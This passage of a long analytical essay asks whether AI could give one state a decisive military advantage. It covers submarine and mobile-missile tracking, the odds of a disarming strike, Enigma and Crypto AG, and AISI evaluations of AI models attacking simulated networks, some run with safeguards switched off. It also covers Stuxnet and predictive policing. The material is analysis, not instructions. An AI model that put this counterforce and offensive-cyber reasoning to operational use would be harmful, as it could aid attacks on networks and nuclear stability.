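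The United States had a temporary advantage in tracking submarines during the Cold War. Its submarines could follow noisier Soviet ones out of port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". According to Winter-Levy, the advantage was never large enough for the United States to disarm the Soviet Union. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it against Russia or China.

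China is now building its own sensor network. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe five layers of sensors across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. Such a network could make it dangerous for American attack submarines to approach the waters where Chinese missile submarines hide, which might make an American disarming strike harder. The network would be much less useful against American missile submarines far out in the Pacific or Atlantic.

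### Mobile missiles

Mobile missiles look more vulnerable than submarines. They travel on large trucks, and cameras and radar work much better on land than under water. Crews hide the launchers in tunnels or under bridges or netting, and drive them to new hiding places at night or under cloud.

Iraq hid its missile launchers well during the 1991 Gulf War. The Atlantic Council reports that Iraq fired some 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Allied aircraft flew about 2,400 sorties over suspected launch sites in western Iraq, with minimal success.

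A search today would have better tools. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night. According to Yang's *A Quick Look at North Korea*, South Korea plans to have about 40 small satellites by 2030, which would cut the time between passes over the peninsula to thirty minutes or less. People could not study so many images quickly enough, but AI could pick out likely launchers. Winter-Levy notes that states already have pictures to train it on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

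Finding a mobile launcher depends heavily on the time between satellite images, because the area it could have reached grows with the square of that time. Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour and leaves just after a satellite photographs it. Thirty minutes later it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. After five minutes, the circle would cover only about 35 square kilometres. Roads and hills would reduce both areas.

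The attacker's missile also takes time to arrive, up to about half an hour from another continent, so even a perfect photograph taken at launch could be badly out of date when the warhead lands. The attacker would have to fire from closer, update the target during flight, or destroy the whole area where the launcher might be. Winter-Levy says that most unclassified models assume the attacker would bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. AI could shrink that area and so reduce the number of warheads needed.

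Pimpale (2026) is more worried than Winter-Levy. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that cost, more than physics, prevents a disarming strike today, and that a large lead in AI could change this. If he is right, the greatest danger may come from AI that makes satellites, drones and missiles cheap enough to build in enormous numbers. That would connect Turchin's manufacturing route with his emphasis on information. But building them would take time, and a rival would probably see at least some of the preparations.

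### Why nearly all is not enough

An attacker that found nearly all of a rival's weapons could still suffer terrible retaliation. Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

If an attacker has the same chance *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* targets, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is *p*^*n*. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

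| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 0.95 | 60% |
| 10 submarines | 0.99 | 90% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 0.99 | 37% |
| 100 mobile launchers | 0.999 | 90% |

A rival with both submarines and launchers would be harder to disarm. If the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it would have only about a 22% chance of destroying them all.

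Even 0.95 is demanding, because the attacker has to detect a submarine, identify it correctly, track it and hit it. If each step works 98% of the time, the chance of completing all four is about 92%. The attacker would then have only a 45% chance of destroying all ten submarines.

Silos add to the problem, even though they aren't hidden. By Lieber and Press's figure, one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, so two would have a 99% chance and three a 99.9% chance. Against 200 silos, using two warheads on each would give only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Using three on each would raise that to 82%, but would take 600 warheads.

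Independence means that missing one target doesn't change the chance of missing the others. Misses are unlikely to be independent when an AI system uses the same software and sensors to find every launcher. One good decoy design could fool it many times. A flaw in its training data could make it overlook every launcher parked in a certain kind of tunnel.

Correlated errors can make an attacker more likely to destroy every launcher. Suppose the system works as intended 98% of the time, giving the attacker a 0.999 chance of destroying each launcher. The other 2% of the time, the rival fools the system, and each launcher has an even chance of surviving. The average chance of destroying each launcher is still about 0.99, but the attacker now destroys all 100 about 89% of the time, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. But the attacker also faces a 2% chance that about fifty launchers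 survive.

An attacker would also have to know that the chance of such a failure was 2% rather than 20%. It could test the system on its own launchers, or track a few foreign ones in peacetime, but it could not rehearse the whole attack against a rival that was trying to survive it. Winter-Levy makes this point about every part of a disarming strike.

### Missile defence

An attacker might accept that a few of its rival's missiles would survive a first strike if it thought it could shoot them down. Lalwani says American missile defence would probably work against a lone intercontinental missile but do far worse against a large number. A counterforce strike might leave the rival with only a few missiles, and a defence might be able to stop those even if it couldn't stop a full attack.

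Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, which carry one single-warhead missile apiece. If all the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 37% chance of avoiding any hit. A defence with an 80% chance of shooting down each surviving missile raises that to about 82%. The same defence would be nearly useless against one surviving submarine that fired 100 warheads, because about 20 would get through.

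AI could help predict where a missile is going and tell real warheads from decoys. It needs reliable data to learn the difference, and rivals have good reason to withhold that data. Winter-Levy suggests that they could also alter their missile tests to mislead an AI trained on them. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. He says the United States is considering a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but would not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

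A country that feared missile defence could also deliver its warheads in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross thousands of miles of ocean. Winter-Levy also mentions smuggling small nuclear devices into enemy territory before a war.

### How a rival could respond

A rival can make its weapons harder to find without matching the attacker's AI. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods for hunting them as evolving together. Many of the best ways to hide missiles are simple, though the main ones have dangers of their own.

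Decoys are perhaps the safest countermeasure. If a country adds 400 convincing fake launchers to its 100 real ones, an attacker that can't tell them apart has to destroy 500 targets. At sea, a decoy may only need to play a recording of a submarine through a powerful underwater loudspeaker. A Russian design bureau has advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 kilometres, though Stefanick says no outsider can confirm how well it works. AI could also produce more convincing false signals, and two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have suggested that deception may be AI's "killer app" in war. The risk is that the attacker responds by building enough weapons to hit the decoys as well.

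A country can also make its forces harder to find by moving them, especially if its launchers can drive faster. In a crisis, it might send all its submarines to sea and scatter its launchers. But it might do the same before starting a war, so a frightened rival could mistake a precaution for preparation for an attack. Lalwani notes that the hider could also shoot down satellites to make gaps in the coverage, but thinks this is more likely during a conflict than in peacetime because it would be so provocative.

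Building more warheads makes it more likely that some will survive an attack. Lieber and Press opposed further arms reductions partly because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. But new warheads can threaten a rival's forces, and the rival may respond by building more. Lieber and Press thought some arms racing was nearly inevitable.

The most dangerous response is probably launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an attack. The policy is meant to deter an attacker, whose warheads would hit empty silos. But leaders would have less than half an hour to decide whether the warning was real, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

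Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which was supposed to trigger retaliation if the leadership was dead. Such arrangements make it less useful to attack launch networks, but they also leave a captain or a machine to judge whether the country or its leadership has been destroyed.

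Rich countries can afford to keep adapting, but Ludvik doubted that smaller nuclear powers could. If he is right, a disarming strike against North Korea is much easier to imagine than one against Russia. But he pointed out that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power able to disarm it ended in such an attack. A state that could disarm only its weakest nuclear rival would still fall well short of a decisive advantage.

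### The danger of believing it works

An AI system that can't find every nuclear weapon could still lead to war if leaders believed it had found them all. Lalwani asks whether an American president would accept a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She expects any sensible president to have doubts. But in a crisis, a leader who already feared a Chinese attack might decide that a doubtful chance to prevent it was better than none.

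China's leaders would also have to guess how well a secret American tracking system worked, and because they could not inspect it, they might overestimate it. If they thought their weapons would not survive, they would have a reason to fire early. Defense Priorities reports that some observers fear smaller nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively". Knowing this, the Americans might be tempted to strike even sooner. Each side could come to fear that the other would strike first, even if neither had wanted war and the tracking system had never worked.

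In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND held workshops with nuclear and AI specialists and concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040. They thought rivals' beliefs about AI might matter as much as what it could do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that beliefs about progress affect the risks governments will take in using AI for nuclear tasks. A country that thinks it is falling behind may install a system before it is reliable.

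Maas, Matteucci and Cooke consider the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons much more likely to lead to a global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous weapons. Even trying to build a disarming capability could be dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that rivals might act before it was ready, perhaps by attacking the AI project.

An intelligence service would struggle to calm these fears. To show that it could not find a rival's submarines, it would have to reveal how it searched for them. If it could find them, proving it would lead the rival to change its patrols, move its launchers or add decoys. The ability to locate hidden weapons is therefore much more useful for a surprise attack than for making threats. To dominate a rival without fighting, a government would have to convince the rival that its weapons would not survive an attack, without revealing enough for the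 rival to protect them.

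## Could AI give one state lasting access to a rival's secrets?

A state that cannot find a rival's submarines with sonar might still learn about their patrols by reading their orders. It could break the code used to radio those orders or hack the computers that store them. Turchin counted codebreaking and hacking as separate routes to a decisive lead, but spies use both to learn what a rival says and writes down. Turchin cited Enigma as evidence that superiority in codebreaking might be enough to win a third world war.

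### Enigma and the bombe

The German army, navy and air force encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a cipher machine with rotating wheels that scrambled each letter differently and a plugboard that swapped letters in pairs. The standard army version had about 159 quintillion possible settings, and operators usually changed the setting every day. Polish mathematicians broke earlier versions in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain and France in July 1939.

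Britain's wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park began by guessing a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a routine weather report. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so they could rule out many places where the phrase might sit. The Enigma operator chose three wheels from five, which allowed 60 arrangements, each with 17,576 starting positions, or about a million combinations. For each combination, a machine called the bombe traced what the guessed phrase implied about the plugboard and rejected any that led to a contradiction, so it never had to try the plugboard's 150 trillion arrangements one by one. People checked the few combinations that survived, then translated the messages and worked out what they meant. By the end of the war, this work took nearly 10,000 staff.

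The decrypted messages helped the Allies steer convoys around submarines and sink ships carrying supplies to German forces in North Africa. Before D-Day, they also helped confirm that German commanders believed the false story of a landing near Calais. To hide the source, the British often sent an aircraft over a supply convoy before attacking it, so that the crews would blame the aircraft. Few commanders saw the messages. German investigators looked into leaks several times and decided that Enigma was safe. The public did not learn that the Allies had broken it until 1974.

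This access was less secure than it sounds. In February 1942 the German submarine fleet added a fourth wheel to its cipher machines, and Bletchley Park could not read most of its messages for about ten months. It regained access with the help of codebooks that British sailors took from a sinking submarine; two of them died in the effort. Meanwhile, German naval codebreakers were reading much of the cipher that protected Allied convoys in the Atlantic. Turchin's informational dominance also requires a state to keep its own secrets, and for part of the war neither side in the Atlantic did so.

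Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that the war would have lasted about two years longer without the decrypts, and possibly four. His estimate assumes that the Allies would have won anyway, and it is hard to check because the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945 and might have used it on Germany. The military historian John Keegan was more sceptical and argued that intelligence helps only a side with enough force to use it. In his best example, decrypted messages gave the British commander on Crete good warning of a German airborne invasion in May 1941, but he still lost the island in under two weeks.

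### How the CIA bought a cipher company

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. The NSA helped design weaknesses into the machines, so that messages looked secure to the customer but American and German codebreakers could read them quickly. Most of the company's employees did not know about the operation. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published the full story in 2020, using the agencies' internal histories.

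Owning the supplier worked for much longer than breaking Enigma. The NSA read Iranian messages during the 1979 hostage crisis, and the Americans passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. In the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The BND left in 1993 because it feared exposure, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

The operation came closest to failing when people used the intelligence it produced. In 1986 President Reagan said publicly that the United States had precise evidence of Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, which gave other customers a reason to suspect their machines. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he knew nothing about the scheme. Press reports in 1995 came close to the truth, and several governments stopped buying, though Iran soon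 went back to the company.

Crypto's machines let the United States read the secrets of allies and weaker states for decades, but not those of its two main rivals, the Soviet Union and China, which never bought the machines. A similar operation today might hide a weakness in software, but a government that expects to be a target can avoid foreign suppliers, as Moscow did.

### What AI changes

AI makes it easier to find the software flaws that most intruders need. The most valuable is a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Paul Chichester of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, says officials have used advanced models to find flaws that "would have taken weeks or months to find". Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, which quotes him, adds that Google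 disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day attack developed by AI. Semafor described the NSA's reported use of Mythos for hacking, which would fit the same pattern.

A service can also attack more targets at once. Skilled hackers are scarce and each can work on only a few networks, but a service with enough chips can run hundreds of copies of a model. It might then attack targets that were never worth an expert's time, such as a small firm that repairs a navy's radios.

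An intelligence service also has to read what it steals. Bletchley Park needed thousands of people to handle short radio messages, and one modern ministry may hold millions of documents. AI can translate them, summarise them and pick out a few hundred for an analyst. This may matter more than the break-ins, because a stolen archive is of little use if nobody reads it. AI reading also gives the victim a new defence, filling the archive with convincing false documents.

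Modern ciphers are much harder to break. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data, has 2^128 possible keys in the version with the shortest keys. A billion machines that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. The bombe succeeded because Enigma's design made it possible to skip nearly all the settings. Mathematicians have looked for a comparable shortcut against AES for more than 25 years, with very little success.

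An AI might still find one. AI has already made some discoveries in this area, which AI companies disclosed in December 2026, but nobody has publicly shown that it can read well-encrypted messages in bulk. A hacker usually doesn't need to break the cipher anyway. The message is readable on the sender's and recipient's computers, so an intruder who controls either one can copy it.

### How well AI breaks into networks

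The best independent measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could finish before April 2025.

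Those exercises test one skill at a time. An attack on a real network may take dozens of steps, so AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which has about twenty machines and requires 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal of the exercise as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, which is close to what an intelligence service would want. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment. The third and hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing confidential research.

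| Simulated network | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

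Ten attempts are too few to show much, and the gap between three successes and six could easily be luck. The Zero Energy results are stronger evidence because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If its true success rate on that network were below about 78%, the chance of that happening would be less than one in twenty.

Zero Energy was harder than the earlier ranges, which had weak defences and a route to the goal that AISI had planted. It had strong defences and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Given only a stated objective, OpenAI's two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools.

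Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the lower price, ten thousand runs would cost about $1.7 million, which is very little for a large intelligence service. A real campaign would cost more, because the service would first have to get into each network and would also pay for failed attempts.

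The test also made several things easier than they would be in a real attack:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had to switch off one of Windows' important protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no real users, old equipment or cloud services.
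- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start. They still had no passwords, but Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as saying that the models had in effect begun from inside.

Some of these points could be less reassuring than they look. An intelligence service can try to get a model without safeguards, and it can gain a foothold in other ways, including through human agents. AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones,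 and he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, describes more limited abilities. Astra scored 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on exercises in evading detection, against 51% for Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That result fits poorly with OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical" for hacking, a level defined partly by the ability to attack hardened targets with new strategies, or to build working zero-day attacks against many hardened critical systems. Irregular and OpenAI probably disagree more about how strong a network's defences must be to count as hardened than about what Astra can do.

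AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend. But only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore cannot tell how much longer the tasks could get before these models began to fail. None of its tasks tests whether a model could stay hidden for a year.

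### Staying inside

Spies want to stay in a network for years, so Irregular's flat score for evasion may matter more than its perfect score for exploiting flaws. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of being discovered each month. It has a 78% chance of staying hidden in one network for a year, but only a 30% chance of staying hidden for five. If it is in twenty networks and the risks are independent, its chance of staying hidden in all of them for a year is below 1%.

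In practice the risks are linked, because a service often uses the same tool in many places. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, an American company, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The Russians used the code to spy on at least nine federal agencies. Then FireEye, a security company, noticed an intruder in its own network and traced it to the update, and within days the other customers knew to check for the same code.

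The software flaws that spies rely on can be found and fixed even when nobody detects the spying. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day attacks in 2017 and found that the flaws behind them stayed useful for nearly seven years on average. They estimated that outsiders would discover only about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws within a year. At that rate, about three-quarters would still be secret after five years, compared with about 3% if defenders using AI found half of the remaining flaws each year.

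Defenders have started using AI to find flaws in their own systems. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test copy of its research platform, and fixed several real problems, including a five-step weakness that cost less than £150 to find. Defenders have some natural advantages here. They can give a model their source code and network plans, let it search without having to avoid detection, and repair flaws before they release the software.

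But a repair protects only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. When the NCSC assessed the threat up to 2027, the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and the agency thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It expected a growing divide between systems that keep up and a large number that do not. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours. It also expects freely available models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, so slow organisations will be at risk from other attackers as well as foreign governments.

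AI therefore seems likely to give spies wide access to badly defended networks and shorter, less reliable access to well-defended ones. A rival's nuclear command is presumably among the better defended. The rival's suppliers, local governments and power companies may be less well defended, and a patient intelligence service can learn a lot from them.

A government can also keep its best secrets away from the internet, or off computers altogether. Osama bin Laden had no telephone or internet connection at his last hideout and relied on couriers. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the newspaper Izvestia reported that the Russian agency that guards the Kremlin was buying electric typewriters. These precautions slow down the running of an army or a country, which helps the state trying to spy on it. To get around them, an intelligence service usually needs an agent, a careless employee or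 a compromised supplier, and a better hacking model helps with only part of that work.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known attack on a system that was not connected to the internet. The malicious program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, targeted the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. It reached the plant's control system on infected USB drives and computers that people carried in. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The attackers knew the plant's equipment in great detail, and the New York Times reported that they had tested the program on similar centrifuges first.

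Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around the end of 2009, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Some of those would probably have broken anyway. A security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet program in June 2010, after it had spread far beyond Natanz, and experts around the world analyzed it.

American officials told the New York Times that Stuxnet had delayed Iran by eighteen months to two years. Outside analysts were more doubtful. Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's enrichment had kept growing and that the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing the plant's weaknesses. By 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and in a deal with six world powers it agreed to remove about 13,000 of them, roughly thirteen times as many as Stuxnet is thought to have broken. The deal did not end the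 dispute, and Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

Turchin cited Stuxnet as a way to disarm an enemy. It got inside one of Iran's most closely guarded sites, but Iran bought or built new centrifuges and searched for the malware. Although AI might have made Stuxnet quicker to write, it would have done much less to stop Iran from recovering.

### A major or a decisive advantage?

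Sotala's test for a major advantage requires the ability to cause a global catastrophe. Reading a rival's secrets does not by itself meet that test, but sabotage might. The access that lets a spy copy a power company's files may also let an attacker cut off the electricity, and an attacker that could keep whole countries without power for months could kill a great many people. Nobody has come close to this. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating switches by hand. A state with models like Astra could attempt far more such attacks at once, so a major advantage is plausible, though the tests so far do not establish it.

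A decisive advantage would require access that also took away the rival's ability to retaliate. Turchin imagined stealing the locations of all an enemy's nuclear weapons and the codes to disable them. The attacker would need this untested access to work everywhere at the moment of the attack, but a routine equipment change might already have removed it. If the rival found the intruder first, it could take this as a sign that an attack was coming.

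A rival's headquarters may not have some of the information a state wants to steal. A missile submarine on patrol listens for orders but rarely transmits, and its captain can choose a course within a large area, so headquarters may not know exactly where it is. A stolen patrol order would narrow the search, but in Stefanick's calculation, hunters who already knew roughly where each submarine was would still probably have needed months to find them all.

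## How well can AI predict attacks, wars and plots?

A spy who steals a rival's orders learns what the rival has already decided, but a state that wants to stop attacks or use a lead safely also needs to know what others will do next. Turchin expected narrow AI to help with this too, through a simulation to predict how people and countries behave, and an "AI police" to find attackers before they acted.

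Predicting attacks, wars and plots involves three different jobs. Finding plotters means picking a few guilty people out of a mostly innocent population. Warning means judging whether an attack or a war is likely in a given place and period. Forecasting a rival means working out what a handful of leaders will choose, sometimes before they have decided. A program may have thousands of past cases to learn from in one job and almost none in another, and only some targets can change their behaviour to avoid being predicted, so a good record in one job is weak evidence about the others.

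### Finding a few plotters among millions

Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, and that an extraordinarily accurate program checks everyone. It catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people. That means it flags 2,970 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of its flags are right. This happens because the base rate, the share of plotters in the population, is so low. Innocent people outnumber plotters by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false positives than correct flags.

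A second, equally accurate test would help greatly if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. It would flag 2,940 of the plotters but only about 300 of the innocent people, so about 91% of those flagged by both tests would be plotters.

Investigators can rarely get a second test like that. A journalist who phones militants, flies to Yemen and receives money from abroad for work will look suspicious in phone, travel and bank records. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged people were also flagged by the second test, 30,000 of them would remain and only 9% of the remaining flags would be right.

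| Search of 300 million people | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 plotters, one test | 303,000 | 1% |
| 3,000 plotters, two independent tests | 3,240 | 91% |
| 3,000 plotters, two tests that share a tenth of their false positives | 32,900 | 9% |
| 15 million opponents of the government, one test | 15.1 million | 98% |

The last row applies the same test as the first to something 5,000 times as common. A tool that is far too inaccurate for finding terrorists could be quite good at finding people who dislike the government. There are also plenty of examples of dissenters to train it on, since many of them say what they think. And a government that wants to frighten its opponents may not care much about false positives. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six state AI systems, including one used in Xinjiang, notes that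 vague thresholds of suspicion can cover protesters or whole ethnic and religious minorities.

### The case against searching for patterns

The 99% in this example is an assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone could reach it. The main one, from Jonas and Harper's *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), is that a program had no stable pattern to learn, because terrorists made few attempts, major attacks came only once every few years, and attackers planned each one differently. A bank, by contrast, can train a fraud detector on thousands of known frauds a year.

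The Combating Terrorism Center's *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism* reports that the United States has gathered petabytes of relevant data over two decades. The data helps investigators look people up, but it covers only a few dozen plots, which gives a predictive model few examples to learn from.

Investigators with no pattern to search for might look for anyone who behaves unusually. Jonas and Harper thought this could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by acting as normally as possible. They also calculated that a 1% error rate would turn about three million Americans into suspects.

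Their alternative was to start from known suspects and follow the connections. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 would have been easy to follow. The CIA knew that two of them, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. Al-Hazmi then lived in San Diego under his own name and was listed in the phone book. Others shared addresses, credit cards and a frequent-flyer number. When the FBI began to look for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it assigned one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and gave him 30 days.

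Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but others shared their view. According to Reason (2009), an expert committee whose members included a former president of MIT and Seattle's police chief also concluded that it was "not possible" to find the digital tracks of terrorists automatically. By contrast, Taipale (2007) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that counterterrorism needed predictive tools, and suggested tamper-proof audit records as one way to control them.

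Soon after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched his records for Muslims whose circumstances looked suspicious to him. His list had 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. That is about 65,000 times the rate of hijackers in the whole population, so the list would have been well worth checking if anyone had been able to draw it up in August 2001. Jonas and Harper pointed out that more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew what the attackers were like. Because he knew, the list proves nothing about prediction, but its error rate is less damning than they made it sound. The value of a mostly wrong list depends on how much work it takes to check each name and what happens to innocent people in the meantime.

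### What cheap AI follow-up changes

AI makes checking much cheaper. If investigators spent 40 hours on each of the 303,000 people in the first row of the table, the work would occupy about 6,700 investigators for a year, roughly half the number of FBI special agents. If a general-purpose model could read each person's records for $10, it would cost about $3 million. Jonas and Harper's objection about wasted time was decisive in 2006 but is now much weaker.

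Their complaint about patterns still holds. A model that rereads the same phone and bank records shares many of the first test's blind spots. It may identify a suspicious traveller as a journalist where a cruder program would not, and that could remove many false positives. But it can't find what a careful plotter kept out of the records. New evidence would have to come from a wiretap, an informant or a search, and officials would then be intruding on the lives of tens of thousands of innocent people instead of rereading files about them.

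Police using a cheap system would also be under less pressure to stop investigating, because it could keep a file open on all 303,000 indefinitely. A force that can afford only a thousand investigations has to choose its suspects with some care.

### Predictive policing

Ordinary crime ought to be easier to predict than terrorism because police have so many past cases. The results are still mostly poor.

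In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a list of 426 people an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND found in 2016 that people on the list were no more likely to become victims than similar people who were not, but that police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Some officers seem to have used the list to find suspects. Three of the 405 people murdered in about a year had been on it. That is well above chance, since the list covered roughly one Chicagoan in 6,000, but the list missed more than 99% of the victims.

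Predictions about places have done no better in the most thorough public check. Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news site, examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Patrols can make accurate predictions look wrong by deterring the crimes, but a Plainfield captain said his department had rarely used the software, if at all. The best result in favor of predicting crime by place comes from a 2015 field experiment by George Mohler and colleagues, several of whom had a stake in the same company, then named PredPol. The algorithm they tested predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did.

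From 2012, Palantir gave New Orleans free software that traced links between people through police records, phone numbers and social media. The police used it to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. Members of the city council did not know about it until Ali Winston described it in The Verge in 2018, and the city let the arrangement lapse within weeks. Murders fell from 193 in 2012 to 150 in 2014, then rose for two years. Nobody can say what the software contributed, because the city was also prosecuting gangs and offering people jobs and training during this period.

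Los Angeles police also used Palantir's software to help track "chronic offenders". The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that nearly half of these people had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

Police data record what the police noticed. If officers search one neighbourhood more often, they find more crime there, and a program trained on their reports will send them back there. A secret service would have the same problem, with fewer cases and no public audit to expose it.

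### Raven Sentry

Attacks can be easier to predict during a war, because they are common. In 2019, American intelligence officers in Afghanistan began to develop an AI system called Raven Sentry, as troop numbers were falling and they had fewer people to watch for insurgents. Colonel Thomas Spahr described the system in 2024 in Parameters, the journal of the US Army War College. The team worked with Silicon Valley engineers and trained a neural network on records of past attacks. To estimate the risk to particular district and provincial centres, they gave the network unclassified material such as news reports, social media posts, weather data and commercial satellite images.

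The network found some patterns that make obvious sense. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon gave little light and it was not raining. Analysts also noticed that some insurgents were attacking the same places at the same time of year as fighters had when they fought the Soviet army in the 1980s.

According to The Economist's account of Spahr's work, by October 2020 an attack followed about 70% of the system's most confident warnings. Spahr thought the system was about as accurate as human analysts and much faster. Those warnings had put the chance of an attack at 80% to 90%, so they somewhat overstated the risk. The 70% figure also leaves out attacks the system failed to predict, and a system can score well on this measure while missing most attacks.

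The trial ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, too soon to show whether the Taliban would have learned to attack on cold or moonlit nights. On August 11, an American defence official told Reuters that the Taliban might take Kabul within 90 days. They took it four days later. Raven Sentry's records of raids on district centres could not have helped much in predicting this, because the outcome depended on whether Afghan soldiers and politicians thought anyone else would keep fighting.

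### Predicting new wars

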